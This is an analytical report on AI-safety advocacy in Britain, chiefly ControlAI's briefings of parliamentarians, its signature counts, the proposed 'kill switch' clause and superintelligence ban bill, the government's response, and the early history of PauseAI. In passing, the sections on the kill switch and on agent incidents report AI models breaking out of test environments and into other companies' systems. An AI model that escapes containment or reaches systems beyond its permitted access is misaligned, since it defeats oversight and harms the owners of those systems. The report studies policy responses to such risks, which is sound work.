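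The most detailed later count comes from lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They got much of their data from ControlAI and let it comment on their draft, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest. On 5 May 2026 they counted 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Some of the 32 may have lost their seats in the Scottish and Welsh elections two days later.

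The list ranges from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to Sir Desmond Swayne, on the right of the Conservatives. ControlAI also names Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister. García Martínez was surprised to find that a politician's background affected how meetings felt more than party did. People who had worked on environmental problems, for example, already knew how hard it is to get countries to act together.

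ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in this period, and about three of them worked on British parliamentarians. Over 16 months, those three did about 48 months of work, or about eight working days for each signature. Counting only the 46 or so MPs, each signature took about a month of one person's work. These figures leave out the colleagues who dealt with journalists and the public, and some of those colleagues probably made the advisers' work easier.

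#### One in three, then one in two

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers had signed after a meeting with a clear request. A year later lgonza reported a rate of 48.5%. The later figure excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting, including those who signed by email or in person before it started, so it measures how often a briefing gained a new supporter.

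Briefings do not appear to account for all the signatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if all of them were with politicians who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would yield about 80 signatures, leaving about 45 politicians who signed for some other reason. Emails from the public probably explain few of those 45. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails through its website, and lgonza estimates that these led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures. Most of the others had probably heard about the campaign from colleagues.

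The rise from a third to nearly a half understates the change, because the later figure includes the early meetings. If a third of the first 70 signed and 48.5% of all 160 did, about 60% of the later group must have signed. Perhaps the advisers had improved, or the politicians had seen more alarming news about AI. Some people who declined in early 2025 may also have signed later, which would raise the overall rate without any change in the briefings.

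#### How fast the list grew

García Martínez describes three phases in the list's growth. The first signature was the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to be alone on a list that mentioned "extinction", and growth was slow until there were about ten. From ten to 40 or 50, the number of signatures rose steadily with the number of briefings. After that, it rose faster than the work put into getting them. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and MPs who saw someone they trusted on the list were more willing to join. More constituents were also writing to their MPs.

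The published totals fit this account up to the end of 2025. A third of the first 70 lawmakers, about 25, had signed by mid-May, and the campaign passed 100 signatures in early December, a gain of roughly 11 a month. The pace then fell to about five a month, and the total took another five months to reach 125. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July.

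In February 2026 García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster. She mainly meant speeches, articles and questions to ministers, which had become more frequent. But the number of signatures was already growing more slowly. ControlAI was by then spending more time on what its existing supporters could do in Parliament, which would explain some of the slowdown. The easiest people to convince may also have signed already, in which case a larger team would not produce signatures at the 2025 rate.

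She mentions two other causes of the growth, both unrelated to ControlAI. Deepfakes had become a political issue once people could easily make sexualised images of others with AI tools, and AI was visibly improving.

### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatures in 16 months was impressive. They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that had tried to win the support of elected politicians or voters, and concluded that it was among the fastest and used the least staff time. They recommended more funding for ControlAI on the strength of this.

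The rates below are each total divided by the length of the campaign in months. The last column counts only MPs, with an assumed 46 for ControlAI.

| Campaign | Signatures | What people supported | All per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | Statement on superintelligence and regulation | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 in 66 months | Climate and Nature Bill | 3.7 | 2.9 |
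| People's Pledge | 87 in 12 months | Referendum on leaving the EU | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 in 42 months | Parliamentary motion for a climate law | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 in 36 months | Open letters against climate policies | 1.4 | At most 1.4 |
| Results UK | 375 in 480 months | Membership of parliamentary groups on aid | 0.8 | No figure |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak, in up to 180 months | Membership, with broad principles | 0.7 | 0.7 |
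| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors in 2 months | Online pledge | 576 | 0 |

The eighth comparison, Greenpeace's Climate Vote, collected more than 223,000 pledges from voters but none from lawmakers, so it has no rate.

ControlAI ranks third in the table by total signatures, behind the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, whose signatories were local councillors, and the Big Ask. If only MPs are counted, it falls well behind the People's Pledge and is level with Zero Hour, a small climate group. lgonza considers Zero Hour the closest equivalent to ControlAI and says ControlAI outpaced it by two to one, but that gap comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. There is a decent argument for counting peers, because they can amend bills. The argument for counting members of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, is weaker, because only Westminster can pass the laws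 the campaign is about.

lgonza counts the campaign from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024. Counted from September, the campaign lasted 20 months and gained about 6.3 signatures a month, fewer than the People's Pledge, even with every legislature included.

The Big Ask probably gathered MPs' signatures much faster than the table suggests. Its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, a proposal that MPs sign to show support and that the Commons rarely debates. These motions lapse at the end of each parliamentary session, so the MPs must have signed within about a year and a half of the campaign's launch in May 2005, not over the 42 months it took to pass the law. That would be about 23 a month. The motion was easier to sign, as lgonza points out, and the campaign had the support of a famous musician and about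 200,000 people who wrote letters. But 18 months after the launch, the government announced a climate bill, which Parliament passed in 2008, while ControlAI had signatures but no government bill at the same stage of its campaign.

#### How hard each request was

The case for ControlAI depends partly on its having asked politicians for more than the People's Pledge did. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as highly difficult and that of the People's Pledge as moderately difficult, because ControlAI asked politicians to take a public position on an unfamiliar and technical subject. lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI started.

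Yet supporters of the People's Pledge arguably took the greater political risk. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs voted for a referendum against their party's instructions. Nobody has had to defy a party leader to sign ControlAI's statement, and one of its three paragraphs asks ministers to keep a promise. lgonza's scale does not distinguish how new a request is from how risky it is to support, though a new request can carry little risk.

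lgonza also says that ControlAI began with none of the advantages the other campaigns had, such as founders with parliamentary contacts, sympathetic public opinion or celebrity supporters. It certainly had no contacts. But public opinion was not hostile, to judge by its own YouGov poll, and García Martínez could open every meeting with a list of names that included Bill Gates and several of the best-known AI scientists. Most campaigns would count that as celebrity support.

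#### Staff time

ControlAI gained about 31 signatories a year per person working on Parliament, which lgonza presents as one of the best results in the set. Zero Hour gained about 45 a year with one or two such people, or 22 to 45 per person, so whether it did better than ControlAI depends on which staff number is right. Counting only MPs, Zero Hour gained more per person with either staff number, at least 17 a year against ControlAI's 12.

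The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that three people with no contacts matched campaigns that had better connections or more staff. It is hard to conclude more from eight cases hand-picked for variety. The cases are well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes ControlAI's result more respectable, since most campaigns do worse. On the other hand, campaigns tend to slow down with age, and the comparison sets ControlAI's first 16 months against more than five years of Zero Hour and 40 years of Results UK. A fair comparison would use the first 16 months of each.

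### What a signature is worth

*The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, written by the plan's originator, argues that the plan's success proves more cautious organisations wrong. Several readers were unimpressed by the signatures. One counted 35 MPs, out of 650 in the Commons, among the 112 people who had signed by early 2026. The reader picked five of the 35 at random and searched for what they had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found nothing, or only remarks about deepfakes, fake nude images or the effect of data centres on the climate. The reader also pointed to an early day motion of 3 February on the harm that chatbots do to children and vulnerable people, which 33 MPs had signed. In this reader's view, a fair number of MPs dislike AI and will sign most things against it.

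A sample of five signatories is tiny, but the result agrees with ControlAI's own figures. According to lgonza, the briefings had led to about 20 public statements on extinction risk by May. If each came from a different signatory, 16% of signatories had made one, so about one of the five would be expected to have done so. Most signatories seem to have done nothing in public beyond signing.

ControlAI can reply that signing is only the third of five steps in its plan, after the first contact and the briefing and before a public statement and action in Parliament. Some signatories have gone further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed, wrote an article in July 2026 calling on the government to treat superintelligence as a threat to national security "while we still have time to act". He later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. CeSIA's executive director wrote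 under the same post that two debates in the House of Lords in one month impressed him, though the critic had noted that the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

Another reader distinguished easy political acts, such as signing a vague statement, from those that would stop somebody making a lot of money, such as passing a law. Giving politicians information may be enough for the first kind, but for the second they have to believe the underlying argument strongly enough to withstand the companies' lobbyists. The plan's originator answered that he wants to build a sequence of public acts, each a little harder than the last, but he did not say how to tell in advance whether people will take the harder steps. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a small minority will. If 160 meetings produced 20 committed parliamentarians, that is still a good result for three staff, and a more believable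 one than 125.

### Who agreed to a meeting

According to ControlAI (2026), the campaign began with emails to all British lawmakers, of whom there are well over a thousand. Roughly a tenth of them accepted a briefing on AI risk, and the 48.5% success rate applies only to this group. The rest ignored the emails, declined, or have not yet found the time, and nobody knows how they would have responded to García Martínez's presentation. Those who accepted were probably more curious than their colleagues, more worried about technology, or more willing to meet campaigners.

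She partly answers this by pointing out how little most of the parliamentarians knew about AI. If four in five had barely used a chatbot, the meetings were not attracting AI enthusiasts. Other kinds of self-selection remain possible, since a politician who knows nothing about AI may already distrust technology companies.

Parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez ignores their compliments and counts what they do, such as signing, making an introduction or offering to sponsor an event. This count doesn't show how many of them would have come to worry about AI anyway. lgonza argues that ControlAI must have been the main reason British parliamentarians had acknowledged the risk of extinction so strongly, since those in other countries had not. But Britain also held the first AI summit and created the AI Security Institute,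 so its politicians had more reason than most to think about the subject.

The better evidence on whether ControlAI's meetings led to signatures is from Canada, where one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months and the campaign had more than 30 supporters by August 2026. Few people would have expected a group of Canadian politicians to sign up against superintelligence without being asked, so the meetings probably caused most of the signatures in both Britain and Canada, even if they did not cause all of the concern.

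### Jaan Tallinn's money

ControlAI's funding attracted attention in September 2026, when politicians in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence within days of each other. Sayer Ji, an American writer, argued in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026) that ControlAI was behind both bills and that its only publicly named funder was Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, worth $124 million according to the EA Forum, and is an observer on its board. RedState, a conservative American site, repeated the story and concluded that powerful AI industry lobbyists wanted the ban for their own reasons.

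Ji later corrected part of the article, though the financial link is undisputed. ControlAI had written the British bill but only advised on the American one. Its role in Britain was public, as Sobel had thanked it in the Commons.

A ban seems unlikely to serve Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to build what the ban forbids. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development that month, Miotti dismissed the idea in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that going more slowly towards superintelligence would do nothing to prevent extinction. An investor who wanted to protect Anthropic would have done better to fund a campaign for pacing.

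A more sophisticated version of the suspicion is that strict rules can hurt small competitors, and developers who publish their models for anyone to modify, more than they hurt the leaders, who have lawyers and large safety teams. The law might have that effect, but RedState offers no evidence that Tallinn chose the policy. The originator of the plan remembers pressure from donors in the opposite direction. When he was raising funds, people repeatedly asked him why ControlAI did not do something less controversial.

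*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on how they manage risk. SaferAI consistently puts Anthropic first, though it has lowered Anthropic's score three times. It has an obvious conflict of interest because it grades its donor's company. The problem is less direct for ControlAI, which does not grade companies and would ban the most advanced work at all of them.

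ControlAI faces the more ordinary risk of depending on one donor. If Tallinn, its only publicly named donor, is also its main one, a change in his interests could end the campaign faster than a hostile government could. Politicians who sign the statement also have a right to know who paid for the briefing. ControlAI would answer Ji better by naming more of its donors than by arguing about motives.

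### Whether a hard demand closes doors

Before ControlAI began its briefings, many policy experts warned that politicians were not prepared to discuss extinction or superintelligence, and recommended talking about current problems instead. The person who devised the plan says they were wrong, and the 125 signatures support his view as far as ordinary members of Parliament are concerned.

He goes further and accuses much of the AI safety community of avoiding the subject to protect its own respectability. In his view, people who believe that AI could kill everyone and do not tell politicians so are being dishonest, whatever the tactical advantages. García Martínez takes the same position more gently. She argues that if an adviser changes the message to please one party, others will notice and stop trusting the adviser. She is willing to bargain over a policy's details, which she compares to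 a building's windowsills, but not over the parts that hold it up.

The critic who had counted the MPs agreed that campaigners should not exaggerate the danger of deepfakes to win support, but doubted that asking for a ban worked better than asking for more money for the AI Security Institute and better tests of AI models. The latter are smaller requests that ministers can grant without a fight. Neither side has shown that its approach achieves more, and the originator's account does not compare the two.

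ControlAI's hard demand may explain why it has had little contact with ministers, but the evidence does not prove this. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI policy between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in that time, and none at the department, although it has briefed the prime minister's office. Industry had almost nine meetings at the department for every one with anybody else, so most small organisations have little contact with ministers, whatever they ask for. ControlAI also chose to concentrate on parliamentarians without ministerial posts.

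The danger is probably greater for other groups than for ControlAI. If officials come to associate AI safety with a ban that the government has rejected, they may be less likely to answer emails from an institute that only wants better testing. The campaign could also help such an institute, because its smaller request may look reasonable next to the larger one. People in the field argue for both views, and the British campaign has not yet produced evidence for either.

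### Germany

ControlAI has begun using the same method in Germany, Canada and the United States. Of the three, only Germany has a vote in the Council of the EU. One employee does the work in Germany and another does it in Canada. In roughly the first two months of 2026, the combined number of lawmakers they had briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100, according to ControlAI's impact report.

By August ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the four countries. It reported supporters in Britain and Canada but gave no figure for Germany.

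## Britain: what followed from the parliamentary signatures

By the start of 2026 more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, but the law it called for was no closer. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but ministers kept putting it off. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that she was considering action in specific areas rather than one big bill, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Over the next eleven months ControlAI's supporters in Parliament made increasingly ambitious requests. The government turned down the main ones, then abruptly changed its tone at the end of November.

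### Two debates in the Lords

On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate on how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Short debates end with a minister's reply and have no vote. According to Hansard (2026), he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He then asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. All three requests are part of ControlAI's own programme and go well beyond the statement his colleagues had signed.

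Other speakers had also encountered the campaign. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited briefings by ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that nobody has a technical solution in sight. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told the House that modern AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece, the line ControlAI uses in its meetings.

When a group's wording appears in a politician's speech, its briefing probably shaped the speech. The shared wording is much weaker evidence that the group created the politician's interest. Fairfax said he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties and had returned to it two years before this debate, when ControlAI had not yet begun its briefings.

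Many peers had worries of their own. Baroness Kidron was more concerned about dependence on American companies, and Baroness Bennett, a Green, about hype and power cuts. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led on embryo research in the 1980s. Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days, so the rule was ready before anyone needed it.

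Lord Leong replied for the government that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models and that most AI should be regulated where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed CeSIA's call for red lines, asked whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

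Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, went further on 29 January and asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Foster also thanked ControlAI and was encouraged that the Lords had debated the matter twice in a month.

Several peers accepted the danger but doubted that a moratorium was feasible. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would block it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko concluded, after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, that nobody could enforce one. He supported Harding's inquiry instead, and suggested consulting on a law that would compel companies to open their models to AISI. Hunt himself praised the Warnock example. Harding's idea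 therefore gained more support between the two debates than the ban did.

The signatures did not persuade the government. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported the minister's view that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI.

### A power to switch AI off

On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that tightens security rules for essential services and data centres. ControlAI helped draft the clause, according to lgonza. Adding it to a government bill was sensible, because ministers make time for their own bills and usually get them passed.

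The clause, which became known as the "kill switch", would have allowed regulations giving the government power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

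Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have awarded compensation.

A less noticed part of the clause required a report every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI". This wording particularly interested ControlAI, whose *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that it could have become the first definition of superintelligence in law.

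MPs debated the clause on 16 June along with many other proposed changes. Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment in the Lords in early September, so the clause had evidently not got into the bill. By then AI models had broken out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

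### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short case for a new law. ControlAI wrote the bill and published a draft.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition depends on what a system could do, however clever it is, which avoids a long argument about intelligence. But building a system to find out whether it meets the definition would be dangerous, so much of the draft deals with "precursors", the things a developer would need or achieve along the way.

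| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI, and anything ministers add | Make large providers keep a register of customers, and make all providers report suspicious use |
| Skills | An AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human control | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the training data |
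| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves | Make it a crime |

A person convicted of developing superintelligence, or of recklessly risking it, could go to prison for life. A company could pay up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is more. The court would order the destruction of the models involved unless it needed them as evidence. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary code would be a defence to a charge of deliberate development.

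The draft would affect some work long before anybody came close to superintelligence. It treats work designed to improve any of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence, the offence that carries a life sentence. This might cover a London firm that trained a model to break into its clients' networks to find weak points. The rule on automated research is looser. It applies only if no person has approved the AI system's plans before each important stage, so a company could comply by having somebody sign them off. A critic of CeSIA's red lines had already objected that such approval would hardly slow the work down.

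The published draft also contains some slips. For example, the fine for ignoring the precautions is attached to a paragraph about how often ministers must review them.

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, ControlAI published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, from more than 70 MPs and peers. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter asked for more than the original statement did, and it drew more than half as many parliamentary signatures as the statement had by May. That supports ControlAI's belief that some politicians will take a series of harder steps, although many of the 70 no longer had ministerial careers to lose.

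#### The government says no

The government declined to back the bill and, on the day of the letter, also rejected the kill switch. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), adding that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them.

That is true, but it is an objection to a different proposal. The clause was meant for an emergency in which a system in a British data centre was doing the damage, and ministers could have used the power whatever happened abroad. A better objection is that the attack might come from a model running in Virginia, which British ministers could not switch off.

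Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave another reason at Labour's autumn conference. He said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks being sued, but that is not a ban. The point about data centres is stronger, but if nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a British ban would have few downsides and, by itself, little effect.

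The bill was due to have its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. There is no public report of a debate or vote that day. Newspapers would very likely have reported a Commons vote for a ban that the government opposed, so the bill most likely stalled. Bills like Sobel's wait behind other private members' bills on these Fridays, and most run out of time. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that this one would not get much further without government support.

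### Burnham's warning

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other Commons committees question the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and cited a letter from AISI. Its experts believed, though they were highly uncertain, that on the current course AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

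Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He said that Britain would put AI at the top of the agenda when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the leaders' summit that November to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for the compact: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

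This was a large change of tone, but it met few of the campaign's requests:

| What the campaign asked for | Where the government stood in early December |
|---|---|
| Recognise that superintelligence threatens extinction | Warned of losing control of AI; Downing Street's account uses neither word |
| Regulate the most powerful models by law | Asked companies to be open and to work with AISI; announced no such law |
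| Ban the development of superintelligence in Britain | Refused in September, with no known change since |
| Take a power to shut AI down in an emergency | Refused in September, with no known change since |
| Seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence | Seeks a G20 compact on control, openness and independent checks |

The last row is the closest match, but the two agreements would do different things. Burnham's compact would let companies keep building more powerful systems as long as people stay in control of them. ControlAI wants them to stop before superintelligence because it does not believe anybody could control it. Burnham has not said what should happen if a company cannot show that its next model is controllable, so it is not yet clear how far apart the two positions are.

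The compact also needs American agreement to cover most of the leading developers. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press (2026). Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reported that he told the UN General Assembly that month that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

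### What changed the prime minister's mind

When Burnham took office in July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. By 30 November he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown. Several developments, some of which began before July, could explain the change.

#### The campaign

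The government rejected the kill switch on the day of the September letter and the bill within days, which suggests that ControlAI's campaign was not decisive. A decisive campaign should have led the government to soften soon after the letter and to adopt a new policy resembling what the 70 signatories wanted. Downing Street's account of the November announcement mentions the AI companies and AISI, but no campaigners, signatories or bill. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but that was before May, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister.

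The G20 is the best evidence that the signatures influenced policy. The signatories asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency to pursue an agreement, and within four weeks he promised at his party's conference to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and develop a new global code. However, Britain was already due to hold the presidency, and the G20 was an obvious place to raise AI. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had also written to Burnham that week to call for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, and Jones explicitly did not want a ban on innovation. Burnham's compact is closer to Jones's treaty than to ControlAI's.

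#### The incidents with AI agents

Mondaq (2026) links the Sobel bill and the Lords amendment to the break-ins by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer, though the shutdown clause predates those disclosures by four months. If the incidents had moved the government, one would expect it to introduce new rules on testing and on reporting failures fairly quickly.

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its cyber bill to help it understand how security incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment is closer to another from the June debate, which would have sent AISI information about such incidents within 72 hours, than to Sobel's clause. It also fits the compact's principle on quick reporting. But the incidents did not persuade ministers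 to take emergency powers, since they rejected the kill switch weeks after the disclosures. Reports of further break-ins kept up the pressure through the autumn, including one in late September about an Australian health website.

#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. These warnings were probably not decisive, since the government did not act in the week when newspapers were widely reporting them.

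Burnham answered a question about AI in the Commons on 9 September and acknowledged "risks to national security". But LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* shows that the question was about a separate report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham pointed to the Cabinet seat he had already given Narayan. Two days later the government rejected the kill switch.

Coxon probably had a greater effect on the public and on backbenchers. Breese credits the resignation with bringing superintelligence to widespread attention, and it may have made the letter of 11 September easier to sign. The resignation did not prompt the Sobel bill, because MPs have to give notice of a Ten Minute Rule bill at least a week ahead.

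#### AISI's letter

The letter from AISI is the most likely influence on what Burnham said. If it was decisive, we would expect him to have repeated its argument, given it as his reason, and changed his policy only after reading it. He did the first two. His central sentence was a quotation from the letter, and recursive self-improvement, which had not featured in the government's September statements, became the main theme.

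However, he had made his G20 promise by early October, before the letter. A prime minister may also publish an expert's letter to justify a decision he has already made, and AISI is part of the government.

AISI had also warned ministers before. In the January debate Hunt quoted its December report, which said that AI might in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The government of the day responded by listing what it was already doing. Since then the evidence had become more alarming. AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Burnham was also new to the job and had a crisis to deal with.

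#### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the week before the hearing, a cyberattack forced the department, which pays benefits and pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack, though nobody had yet established who was behind it. If the attack moved him, one would expect him to show a sudden interest in cyber defence and much less in AI systems that build other AI systems.

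The domestic half of his announcement fits the attack very well. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, promised to consider extending the cyber bill's rules to government services, and scheduled a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. The G20 compact does not follow from an attack like this, which human criminals or a hostile state may have carried out with AI's help.

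The attack and the letter together explain most of what happened on 30 November. The attack gave Burnham a reason to speak that week, and AISI supplied the argument. Tom Ough, an UnHerd writer quoted in The Week, also thinks it took both to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Without ControlAI, there would probably have been no Sobel bill or shutdown clause, and fewer peers would have talked about extinction, but the prime minister's statement would probably have been much the same.

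The campaign could still turn out to have mattered more than this. For instance, if the compact or a later British law adopted the draft bill's treatment of automated AI research, that would be hard to attribute to the cyberattack.

### Who ministers met

Whatever influenced Burnham, campaigners had far less access to ministers than companies did. Up to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

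The totals are not quite consistent. If industry had 8.7 meetings there for every one of those 28, it had about 244, but lgonza also gives a figure of 314. The larger number may include industry allies that the ratio leaves out. Industry had far more meetings on either count.

The count is a poor measure of ControlAI's performance, because ControlAI was trying to meet backbenchers and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. The published records also omit informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers, so the industry's true number is higher and ControlAI's may be too. Technology ministers have ordinary reasons to meet technology companies, as lgonza acknowledges. The count stops seven months before Burnham took office, so it describes the government that dismissed the Lords in January better than the one that spoke up in November.

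A count of meetings also does not include what the visitors said. On 28 November, two days before the hearing, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and asked how worried they were about the pace of progress. There is no record of a similar call to a campaigner. But Amodei had been warning in public that AI could endanger all of humanity, and Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. The industry's access may have helped the campaigners' cause in this case.

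## PauseAI: protest and lobbying by volunteers

PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that immediately stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. This is a more immediate demand than ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, and PauseAI has far fewer paid staff than ControlAI. PauseAI called for a "temporary" pause until September 2025, when it dropped the word because some supporters thought it implied a quick solution to the safety problem.

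Under the proposal, a new international agency would decide when anyone could train a stronger system, and a large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. Enforcement would depend on the few companies that make advanced chips possible. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told members of the European Parliament that this gives Europe leverage, because the chips require machines from ASML in the Netherlands and optics from Zeiss in Germany. But withholding those machines to stop American developers would be far more drastic than signing a treaty.

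### From a chat server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, starting with a server on the chat platform Discord. A handful of people came to its first protest that month. A year later, before the Seoul summit, Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted protests in thirteen countries. The protests were small, with about 20 people attending in London, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). PauseAI had registered as a foundation in February 2024 but told donors it could not yet afford full-time staff.

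PauseAI's first full-time employee, an organiser from the trade unions, left at the end of 2025 after a year. By then the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had given it enough money to advertise four paid posts. In December 2025 the leadership changed. Meindertsma now sits on the board, and Fournes, a former deep learning engineer who had spent two years building the French chapter without pay, runs the organisation.

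Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe the federation that replaced a leadership team of about twenty volunteers. National chapters adopt the same charter, public positions and code of conduct, and decide almost everything else themselves. They are separate legal entities and are supposed to raise their own money. The global organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name. PauseAI US is outside the federation.

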